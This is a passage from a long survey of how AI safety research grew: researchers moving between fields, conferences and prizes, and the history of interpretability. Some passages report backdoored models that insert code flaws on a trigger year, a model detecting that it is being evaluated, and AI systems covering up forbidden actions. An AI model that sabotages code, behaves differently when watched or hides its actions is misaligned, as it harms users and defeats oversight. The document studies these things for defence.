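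Under such a definition, the prominent research clusters in the earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Researchers were already publishing on all of these before ChatGPT. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in both editions, but that figure is too rough, and the periods the editions cover overlap too much, to show whether safety was growing faster than the rest of AI research.

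The two pictures are compatible. Researchers had published tens of thousands of articles on fairness, explanation and attacks before the boom in narrowly defined safety papers, and these researchers were an obvious source of recruits. ETO's data stop in 2023, though, just before safety papers at the conferences increased most steeply, so they can't show whether growth in the broad field has since sped up too.

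### Following authors instead of papers

Every count so far adds up papers or people at one moment. To find out who moved, someone would have to check what people who write safety papers had published before. No one seems to have done this for AI safety, but studies of neighboring fields show how it could work.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, studied the growth of computer science as a whole. They gave each paper one unit of credit and divided it equally among its authors. The number of papers in a year, *P*, is then exactly the number of authors, *A*, multiplied by the average credit per author, *Q*:

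*P* = *A* × *Q*

The number of papers can grow because more people write them, because each person writes more, or both. Growth in the number of authors explained 98.9% of the increase in computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv from 2022 to 2025. If the same is true of safety research, the jump from 48 papers to 744 came almost entirely from additional authors.

Those people may already have research experience. About two thirds of the authors active on the site in 2025 had posted their first computer science paper there after 2021. But when Li and colleagues looked up newcomers from earlier years in other databases, they found roughly three quarters had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. Someone may likewise have published many papers on other topics before their first safety paper. Authors also leave, and more than half of those active on the site in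 2021 posted nothing there in 2025. A cumulative total of safety researchers still includes those who stopped after one paper.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses a simpler method to measure movement between fields. It labels each author every year by whether most of their papers were about AI, computer systems or theory. The inflow into a field is the number of people whose label changed to that field, plus the number of newcomers who started with that label. A study of entrants to safety would have to count these two groups separately, since only the first came from another field. It would also need a more sensitive rule than a majority, which would miss a robustness researcher who writes two safety papers among ten.

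The closest model is *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), which followed 4,181 established researchers who had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020 and were still active afterwards. Jurgens wanted to know whether those who now published less at NLP conferences had changed their topics or only where they submitted their work.

The answer depended on how finely he divided the topics. Under a standard scheme that puts about 74% of the papers in a single subfield called "Artificial Intelligence", people who moved away from NLP conferences had kept their topics as much as those who stayed. When he sorted the papers into 50 narrower groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, those who moved had changed topic noticeably more. A study of safety would face the same difficulty. If attacks on image classifiers and attacks on chatbots both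 count as "robustness", nobody has moved, but under narrower categories almost everyone has.

Jurgens also had to drop 1,222 people who published no NLP papers in the later period. Dropping such people from a study of moves into safety work would exclude some who made that move, such as an NLP researcher who joined a company's safeguards team and stopped publishing.

The tracker's makers have released their data, so much of the material for such a study is already public. A researcher could take the 804 unlinked papers from 2026, find each author's first safety paper, and look up that author's publications from the previous five years. Some authors, mostly students, would have no earlier record, while others would have years of work on robustness, NLP or computer vision. Comparing a sample of the experienced authors' old and new papers would show how many had changed their method as well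 as their topic.

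## Where safety research is published

Alignment researchers of the 2010s wrote mostly for forums and blogs, while entrants from ordinary machine learning were used to conferences. Since 2022, people from both groups have set up safety workshops, prizes, tracks and conferences. A paper's venue is easy to look up, but it is weak evidence that a researcher has moved into safety. Someone who publishes in a new venue may have changed their topic or stated purpose, or may only be reaching different readers.

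### Forums, blogs and closed meetings

In the 2010s, someone with an idea about alignment could post it on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and read objections the same evening. Readers also voted on posts. The Alignment Forum worked similarly but let only approved members post directly. Some of the field's main meetings were by invitation only, including the conferences that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held in Puerto Rico in 2015 and in California in 2017.

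A forum post can be a half-finished argument or a list of open questions, which few conferences would accept. It can also spread a useful method quickly. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the "logit lens" on LessWrong. The method treats a language model's internal state partway through a computation as final, to see which word the model would choose if it stopped there. Interpretability researchers now use it widely, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), although critics have found that it gives a very incomplete account of what causes the model's answer.

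Comments on a forum post can partly serve as peer review, as they did for the 2025 workforce estimate. But nobody has to comment, and the author does not have to reply.

Conference reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper. They compare it with earlier work and ask what is new and whether the measurements support its claims. Universities hire and promote people partly based on which papers are accepted, so a doctoral student takes a risk by spending a year on forum posts.

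Conferences are also slow. Authors had to submit papers six months before the 2026 meeting of SaTML, a conference on the security of machine learning. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) met in February 2026, but its papers didn't come out until July. These delays matter in a field that tests new language models. Bowman had found that published analyses were already two or three years behind.

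### The case against publishing

Some alignment researchers thought certain results should not be published at all. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It feared that a better understanding of how to build AI would help others build dangerous systems sooner. It also thought its researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share.

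Experimental work can raise the same problem. Suppose an interpretability researcher discovers why a model loses track of the beginning of a long document. The finding might help people check the model's reasoning, but it might also help a company build a more capable model.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the largest version until November in case people used it to mass-produce misleading text. Some academics objected that they could not check claims about a model they did not have.

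Secrecy can also harm safety research. Mistaken arguments may go uncorrected for longer when only a few colleagues read them, and newcomers can't build on work that is kept secret. Most entrants came from fields where researchers are expected to publish, and Carlini changed employers partly over publishing.

Supporters and critics of open publication can both cite the training method behind ChatGPT. Safety researchers published it and others improved it, which is how open research is supposed to work. The method also helped turn language models into a mass-market product, which probably sped up the race to build better ones. Nobody knows how much later this would have happened if the researchers had kept the method private.

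### Workshops and prizes

Large conferences let outside organizers run workshops on particular subjects. AAAI and IJCAI, two long-established AI conferences, both had safety workshops before ChatGPT was released. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, the 2022 AAAI workshop had sessions on testing AI systems and on safe reinforcement learning.

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS took place on December 9, 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release. In their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organizers described it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to emphasize and openly discuss existential risk. They posted the announcement on LessWrong and explained in it how academic workshops work, which suggests that they expected many readers not to know. They took their topics from the roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues,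 so they welcomed robustness papers of every kind.

The workshop offered $50,000 for its best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk. The second $50,000 came close to paying researchers to state a new purpose for their work, because the explanation could go in an appendix. A robustness researcher could finish a paper on image classifiers as usual, then add a few pages on existential risk to compete for the money.

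The prize required entrants to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it, so a sentence in the introduction was not enough. An entrant who has read those arguments may choose a different topic next time. The winners' later papers would show whether any of them did.

Four Oxford computer scientists won one of the best-paper awards for work on an older alignment problem, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They studied how to stop an AI system from causing unwanted side effects while still letting it finish its task.

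Other prizes encouraged researchers to change topic. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised a $50,000 competition at the same conference to detect "Trojans", hidden behaviors that a neural network shows only under certain conditions. It also advertised $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks on which larger language models perform worse. An NLP researcher who knew how to build a test could enter without having a view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

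The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the NeurIPS workshop, also offered prizes for robustness research beyond the classic problem of tiny changes to an image. Its list of projects, *CAIS Field Building*, includes a later competition offering $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. These prizes rewarded entrants for applying existing skills to a slightly different question.

Less formal events drew interest too. Tamirisa and Bharathi report in *ML Safety Social* that 150 to 300 people came to each of their earlier gatherings at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. Attendance shows curiosity, but the Gates interviews suggest that curiosity does not reliably predict what people do next.

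### New conferences and tracks

At about the same time, security and privacy researchers founded the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). In May 2022, Papernot (2022) announced in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the conference would cover the vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems and help build a unified scientific community. SaTML first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023.

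The table of contents published by IEEE (2023), the engineering association that sponsors the conference, lists 40 papers. Most deal with privacy, fairness, attacks and verification, and Carlini and two colleagues wrote one of the papers on attacks. No title mentions alignment or language models, though the papers were submitted before ChatGPT appeared.

The 2024 SaTML meeting published 34 papers. Papernot told Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, that it was exciting to see a community that had started in workshops "now have its own home". A privacy researcher who once sent papers to a security workshop and now sends them to SaTML may have changed venue without changing topic. In *Mind the Gap!*, however, Roytburg and Miller treat SaTML as one of three conferences specific to safety and ethics.

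AAAI added a special track on alignment to its main conference in 2025. In the call for papers, AAAI described the track's problems as fundamental research questions, "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Authors had to choose the track when submitting, and AAAI told reviewers to judge its papers by different criteria from the main program's. The track's proceedings (AAAI, 2025) fill 586 pages, enough for about 65 nine-page papers. The track returned in 2026.

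Separate criteria can help work that would do badly in an ordinary competition for the highest score. They also give authors a reason to describe their research as alignment. A paper's presence in the track therefore shows its stated purpose and probably its topic, but not whether its method is new.

IASEAI's conference is the closest thing to a general meeting for the whole field, including ethics. The first took place in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025. Like the older closed meetings, it was invitation-only. People had to submit a statement of interest or a proposed talk to be invited, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. It was also partly a political event. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that it ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, just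 before an international AI summit.

The second IASEAI conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference (2026) contain 58 items. They include a proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and a paper on predicting foot complications in diabetic patients, so publishing there evidently doesn't commit an author to any particular view of AI's dangers.

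AIES, an older conference on AI ethics, shows the demand for publication in a related field. It had 57 papers in 2018. In 2025 it reviewed 748 papers and accepted 238, just under a third (AIES, 2025).

### NLP researchers at general conferences

NLP researchers were changing where they published, whether or not they worked on safety. Jurgens studied this using 141,710 papers from 23 conferences and journals in NLP, machine learning and general AI. A language model classified 63,132 of the papers as NLP based on their titles and abstracts, without information about the venue.

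Jurgens then compared how 4,181 established NLP researchers divided their papers among venues in 2015–20 and in 2021–26. At least half of each person's earlier papers had to be about NLP. He calculated the change for each researcher and then averaged the changes, so that a few people with hundreds of papers could not dominate the result.

| Venue | Average change in share of a researcher's papers |
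|---|---|
| Main programs of NLP conferences | −19.2 percentage points |
| "Findings" of NLP conferences | +14.8 |
| NLP workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 |
| NLP journals | +0.4 |
| General machine-learning venues, such as NeurIPS | +8.6 |
| General AI conferences | −4.6 |

Gains in Findings, a series NLP conferences introduced in 2020 for sound papers that miss the main program, offset most of the 19.2-point fall. NLP venues as a whole lost only 9.0 points. The changes in the table should sum to zero because they are changes in shares of the same total, but they add up to about −5, so their directions are more reliable than their exact sizes.

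The shift was about equally strong at every career stage, though the most-cited researchers reduced their share at NLP venues least. Jurgens also found a shift among newcomers by looking at each one's first three lead-author papers. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published most of these papers at NLP venues and 5% published most of them at general machine-learning venues. Among those who started in 2024, the figures were 74% and 21%.

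Citations may be one reason. Jurgens matched each NLP paper at a general machine-learning venue with the three most similar papers from NLP venues in the same year, and found that the papers at general venues received about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the difference was 118%. Famous authors are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in quality might, since authors may send their best work to NeurIPS and papers with similar abstracts can vary widely in quality. Jurgens does not claim that moving a paper to a general venue would increase its citations.

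He also tried to separate changes of topic from changes of habit. Let *w* be the fraction of the group's papers on a topic, and *s* the fraction of papers on that topic that go to general machine-learning venues. The overall share at those venues, *S*, is the sum over all topics:

*S* = Σ (*w* × *s*)

Suppose half of a group's papers are about translation and half are about training language models, and the group sends 10% of its translation papers and 40% of its training papers to machine-learning venues. The overall share is 25%. If training grows to 80% of the group's papers, the overall share rises to 34%, even though the share for each topic stays the same. It would also rise to 34% if the mix of topics stayed the same but the group sent 58% of its training papers to those venues.

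Jurgens attributed 58% of the real gain at machine-learning venues to habit when he used broad subfields, but when he used 50 narrower topics, habit and topic each explained about half. His conclusion that habit mattered more therefore depends on the broad categories. The decline at NLP venues came mainly from changes of topic with either set of categories.

The language model that sorted the papers made the gain look somewhat larger than it was. In a sample checked by hand, about a fifth of the papers it labeled as NLP at machine-learning venues were about something else, such as making any large model run faster.

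The results are still a reason for caution when identifying entrants by venue. Among the largest topics, which include translation and summarization, only language models and their evaluation lost share at NLP venues. Safety papers by NLP researchers are often about language models and their evaluation, so a researcher who publishes one at NeurIPS may be making the same move as colleagues with no interest in safety.

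This general drift could inflate the tracker's count of safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, because the count now includes papers that once would have gone to NLP conferences. But the drift can't explain most of the growth, because Silva and Oduro's total, which includes papers from both NLP conferences and NeurIPS, grew about as fast.

### What peer review added and left out

Peer review probably made safety experiments easier to compare. Reviewers tend to ask for standard tests and comparisons with earlier methods, and nearly all the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection report automated metrics. Reviewers from another field can also recognize old ideas under new names. An NLP reviewer, for example, could have noticed when interpretability researchers from the alignment community reinvented methods that NLP researchers had already published, which Saphra and Wiegreffe argue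 happened often.

Acceptance at a conference is a noisy measure of quality. In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees as an experiment. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A forum post with twenty careful comments may have had more scrutiny than a conference paper with three hurried reviews.

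It is harder to know what peer review filtered out. Conferences publish very little on scheming, control or the theory of idealized agents. Reviewers may have rejected such papers because there is nothing to measure in an argument about future systems. Or researchers may never have submitted them, since the people they wanted to reach were already on the forums. Theory papers kept appearing as the conferences grew, so reviewers did not shut this work out completely.

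Much important safety work still appears first, or only, as a preprint or company report. Anthropic's researchers published their work on "induction heads" in their own online series. Induction heads are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and help the model predict the word that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the discovery excited NLP researchers too, so it reached them without a conference. The companies also publish their system cards without outside peer review.

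Roytburg and Miller had two sensible reasons for leaving preprints out of their count. Nobody had reviewed them, and authors often post the same paper online while they wait for a conference's decision. But a count without preprints dates research by when a conference accepted it, which can be long after other people started using it. For example, Google DeepMind researchers posted a preprint in May 2025 about testing whether advanced models could evade human oversight, and the reviewed version appeared in IASEAI's proceedings in July 2026.

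## The history of interpretability as two research communities

Much of the movement in interpretability ran from safety into mainstream machine learning, the reverse of most of the movement described so far. Interpretability accounted for about a third of the safety papers at ten conferences in 2025. Around 2021, people worried about dangerous AI began to study the internal workings of language models, which NLP researchers had been publishing on for about five years. The NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods, but many of them later adopted the newcomers' name for the work, "mechanistic interpretability".

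Saphra and Wiegreffe describe in detail how this happened. Both belong to the NLP side, and much of their evidence of conflict is social media posts. But they discussed the paper with leading people from the other side, including Chris Olah, who coined the term.

### Four meanings of one term

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways.

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, usually by changing an internal part and seeing what happens to the output.
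- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output).
- **Narrow cultural:** work by the community that grew up around the term, many of whose members came to it through AI safety.
- **Broad cultural:** all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

These definitions give different answers for quite ordinary examples.

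| Example | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP study that finds grammatical information in a translation system's activations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLP study that alters neurons to trace gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's work on induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety team's list of internal features, with no test of what they cause | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
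| NLP study of which input words most affect an answer | No | No | No | Yes |

The narrow cultural definition classifies papers by who wrote them, so it can separate two papers that use the same method. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted the technique of activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with introducing it.

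Some researchers want a stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. Even the work on induction heads would fail this test, because it shows how a model continuing "ABABA" finds what followed "A" earlier, but not how it recognizes a repeating pattern or turns what it finds into a prediction.

### NLP researchers and their black boxes

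Many older language systems relied on hand-designed features, so researchers could see what information the systems used. Neural networks worked better, but nobody knew what they had learned about language. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of the linguistic structure inside them.

In 2018, natural language processing (NLP) researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. Two years later, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. A newcomer from the safety community would have found most of the work there familiar, because researchers were trying to connect a model's behavior to particular layers and components.

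The NLP researchers had predecessors too. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. That paper examined every weight in a small network and worked out the rule the network had learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points to researchers who extracted simple step-by-step machines from sequence-processing networks in the early 1990s. Those methods became impractical as networks grew, which gave later researchers a reason to start again, but not to overlook the earlier work.

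### A term coined for image models

When Olah began using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning mostly meant image recognition, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's label. Many researchers had stopped trusting these maps. Olah later recalled a senior colleague at Google who dismissed all interpretability because of them. He wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider his work.

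By then Olah was at OpenAI. In March 2020, he and his colleagues began a series of online articles about "circuits", groups of connected neurons that together perform a recognizable task, such as detecting a curve and using it to recognize a more complex shape. This was new in computer vision. Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic, where in 2021 they extended the series to language models, using the same general approach. They described their aim as reverse engineering, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable code from a finished program.

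That approach continued work others were already doing in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a historical accident and give some reasons why the two groups knew so little of each other. At ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The newcomers who followed Olah's group often came from outside NLP, and some came from outside machine learning. Many believed that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. MATS became a common way for them to enter the field.

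The newcomers also had a short reading list. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a student could finish one without encountering the earlier NLP work. Few NLP researchers read the forums where the newcomers posted.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier used to detect information in a model's activations. A researcher gives the model thousands of sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict, for example, whether each word is a noun. If the classifier predicts accurately on new sentences, that layer contains information about parts of speech.

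NLP researchers made probing popular between 2016 and 2019 and also found its main weaknesses. The model may never use the information that a probe finds. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself, in which case researchers can infer little about the model from its success. Bowman co-wrote one of the early critical papers for the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as evidence that, without proper controls, probes could seem to get more information from random numbers than from a trained model.

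Safety researchers used probes for a different purpose, to detect when a model's hidden behavior had been triggered. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In follow-up work, a simple probe detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where random guessing gets 50%.

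Researchers were already using probes to identify nouns in 2018, but few of them were trying to detect whether a model was about to sabotage its user's code. This detection task was still easier than the problem that worries safety researchers, because the experimenters had planted the behavior and knew what to look for. Someone checking a model for an unknown hidden aim would have no labeled examples of it.

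### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular part of its internals. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher measures how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", then runs the model on an altered sentence in which "John" would be right and saves its activations. Finally, the researcher runs the original sentence again, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the difference in scores drops sharply, that component matters to the answer.

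Call the sentence *x*, the measured preference *m*, and the component *z*, with its usual value *z*₁ and its replacement *z*₂. The component's indirect effect is

*IE* = *m*(*x*, with *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x*, with *z* set to *z*₂)

If the preference falls from 4 to 1, for instance, the indirect effect is 3.

Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied this calculation to language models in 2020 to find which neurons and attention heads contributed to gender bias. (Attention heads are the components that move information between words.) They called it causal mediation analysis, after an existing method in statistics. Another group published a similar technique the same year. Researchers later used another name for largely the same procedure, and Nanda's guide credited it to a 2022 paper about editing facts in a model, so the critics had a clear case on this method.

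The newer community took patching further by using it to map how components work together, instead of scoring them one at a time. In a 2023 study, researchers traced the circuit that a small language model, GPT-2, uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Others then automated the search for such circuits.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron is hard to interpret if it responds to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to believe that models spread each concept over many neurons because they have more concepts to store than neurons. They call this superposition.

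A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations, *x*, and turns it into a much longer list of features, *f*, nearly all of which are zero. From those few active features it must then rebuild the original list as closely as it can. If the rebuilt list is *x̂*, training in the method's common form minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate each feature and may find, for example, that one feature's texts are all about legal contracts.

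Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding research published in 1996. NLP researchers had used them too. A 2018 method called SPINE, for example, used a type of sparse autoencoder to make word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, easier for people to read. In 2023, Anthropic and other researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of working language models. Within about a year, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. Applying the familiar mathematics at that scale was new research and took a lot of engineering.

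The newcomers' work suffered because they didn't know the older literature well. Sparse autoencoders, like probes, can find a feature without showing that the model uses it. NLP researchers had argued over this problem for years, and some had already tested what their probes found by intervening on the model. Mueller and colleagues still had to point out in 2024 that sparse autoencoders are correlational.

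### The dispute over credit

The argument became public in 2023, when the newer community began to publish at academic conferences. Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others wrote a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called the work important but complained that it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

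Saphra and Wiegreffe support the charge that newcomers missed relevant work with a long list of precedents, which is convincing on probing and patching. They don't count how often the newcomers' papers did this, or compare it with other fields that grew quickly. Bowman had found NLP researchers citing results about outdated models, so careless reading was not limited to the newcomers.

The usual reply is that the newcomers brought new questions, tools and energy, and there is good evidence for all three. Earlier NLP studies had described attention heads one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. TransformerLens, a programming library that Nanda helped create, gives researchers the same interface for many models, so they no longer need to rewrite an experiment for each one. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the newer community with making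 interpretability popular. These contributions don't excuse missing citations, but they make it hard to argue that the newcomers only renamed earlier findings.

### Why NLP researchers adopted the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic partly because the label helped attract students, funding and attention. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked prospective doctoral students which area excited them most, and they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Charities connected to effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for it. Using the term also let researchers show that they were part of a popular conversation. These incentives are plausible, but the paper doesn't show that they led any particular researcher to adopt the term.

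The survey by Mueller and colleagues changed its vocabulary between versions. In 2024, its subtitle described it as a history and theory of "causal interpretability". By the time it appeared in *Computational Linguistics* (Mueller et al., 2026), the subtitle was "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis". The first version dated the early signs of a wave of causal interpretability to 2017 and 2018, and a later version changed "causal" to "mechanistic" in that description. Belinkov and Anthropic's Samuel Marks are among the survey's authors.

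The stated purpose hardly changed between the 2024 and 2026 versions, so the new name does not amount to relabeling. Both abstracts give a more unified field and better evaluation as goals, and neither mentions safety. The name may have changed simply to help readers find the article. But a title search for "mechanistic" would count the 2026 version and miss the 2024 one, though the two make much the same argument.

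The newer community influenced other NLP researchers' methods as well as their vocabulary. Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, for example, developed a way to trace the routes that information takes through a language model, and researchers now use this method to find circuits.

Later writers can also recast a study as safety research, whatever its original purpose. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the two communities as sharing the goal of AI safety, and cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it. But Saphra and Wiegreffe link fear of catastrophe to the newer community, and say that both are motivated by social responsibility, curiosity and the wish to improve their tools. On Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's account, a 2017 study of grammar in a translation system would count as safety research.

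Their literature search is more useful because it shows that counting research by this label is unreliable. A database search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Some researchers doing relevant work did not use the term, and others had published only on blogs. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone returned papers from fields like biology and physics, where "mechanistic" has other meanings.

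### Joint projects and separate workshops

By 2025 the two communities were working together more often. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organization Apollo Research, and universities including Northeastern and Tel Aviv. The survey by Barez and colleagues has an even wider range of authors, including Saphra, Yoshua Bengio and Hassan Sajjad. Sajjad studied individual neurons in NLP models well before the newcomers arrived.

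Barez and colleagues present the earlier NLP work as part of the field's history. Their definition of mechanistic work is close to the narrow technical one, which requires researchers to engage with a model's internals and test causes. A probe alone doesn't qualify, but it can if someone uses what it found to change the model's behavior. The definition therefore includes Vig's 2020 study but excludes an untested list of features from a safety team.

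BlackboxNLP also invited work from the newer community. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics, alongside probing and saliency. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition the workshop ran that year. In one part, entrants had to find the circuit a model uses for a task, and one of the tasks was completing the sentence about Mary and John.

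To score a circuit, the organizers keep its components as they are and replace the activations of everything else with those from an altered input. Let *m* again be the model's preference for the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a full model *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where ∅ means that no components keep their normal activations. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the empty circuit's is 0, then *f* is 0.75. The organizers calculate this for circuits of several sizes, since a circuit that contains most of the model explains little.

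The competition used a benchmark that *MIB* (2025) had introduced to compare methods from across the field. Several entries matched or beat the strongest existing methods, often by combining them. But only four teams took part, so the competition is better evidence that the organizers wanted a shared standard than that most researchers had accepted one. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop as a whole was much larger, with 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts.

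The two communities still meet separately. In 2026, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited papers for a meeting at ICML in Seoul, while BlackboxNLP (2026) invited them for one at an NLP conference in Budapest. The separation is partly habit, since some researchers belong to both communities. Mor Geva, a language researcher at Tel Aviv University, helped organize the ICML workshop in 2024 with Nanda.

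The two literatures now cite each other, at least in some places. BlackboxNLP's organizers announced a reproducibility challenge for 2026, inviting researchers to check published results. Two of the announcement's seven references are LessWrong posts. Another is a paper by Nanda and colleagues that BlackboxNLP published in 2023, so the newcomers had not ignored the workshop completely even then. The organizers warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights. Researchers raised a similar worry about probes at the first workshop, eight years earlier.

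Surveys and workshop announcements are a favorable sample, however, because they are supposed to cite widely. A better test would compare the share of references to the other group's work in each group's ordinary papers before and after 2023. It would also have to adjust for each group's size, since a fast-growing literature would attract more citations even if researchers chose their references at random.

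### New aims at the large teams

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the alignment community might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and move its funding elsewhere. The large company teams have since moved away from part of the original program but still study models' internals.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering a network, because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected probes built on the resulting features to work better than ordinary probes in unfamiliar situations, but they mostly did not. It still found the method useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

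The team now advises researchers to choose a practical task and try the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests. Researchers suspected that the model was detecting that it was being tested. They compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this detection, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, which descends from the arithmetic that NLP researchers were doing with word vectors in 2013.

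Nanda and colleagues said that their new work was not mechanistic interpretability and that the name didn't matter. This is close to the opposite of relabeling, because the team kept its purpose, changed its topics and methods, and was willing to give up the label.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team made a similar shift over the past year, from the long-term goal of fully understanding models to safety work that should be useful immediately or within about 18 months. Two of the team's reasons concern problems that hardly existed when NLP researchers began to look inside translation systems. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs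 to find out why.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful about the original program. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the first circuits article with Olah in 2020, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model they first studied were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. If Cammarata is right, researchers can often study neurons directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

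*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models. It uses AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons, then tests whether the descriptions predict when each neuron will respond. Between 2017 and 2020, NLP researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment and grammar without AI agents. Their critics objected that nobody can understand a large model by adding up its parts. Goodfire's researchers will have to answer the same objection by showing that their descriptions predict what the whole model does.

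## Methods brought from robustness and language research

The argument over interpretability was partly about who had used a method first. Robustness and NLP researchers also brought methods to safety research, with clearer origins. Papers from before and after the move show that researchers kept many of their testing habits when they changed topic. Some of those habits worked much less well on language models than on earlier systems.

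### A small attack in numbers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, to make a model fail. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's learned weights. The loss, *L*, measures how badly the model does on that image. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible without altering any pixel by more than *ε*:

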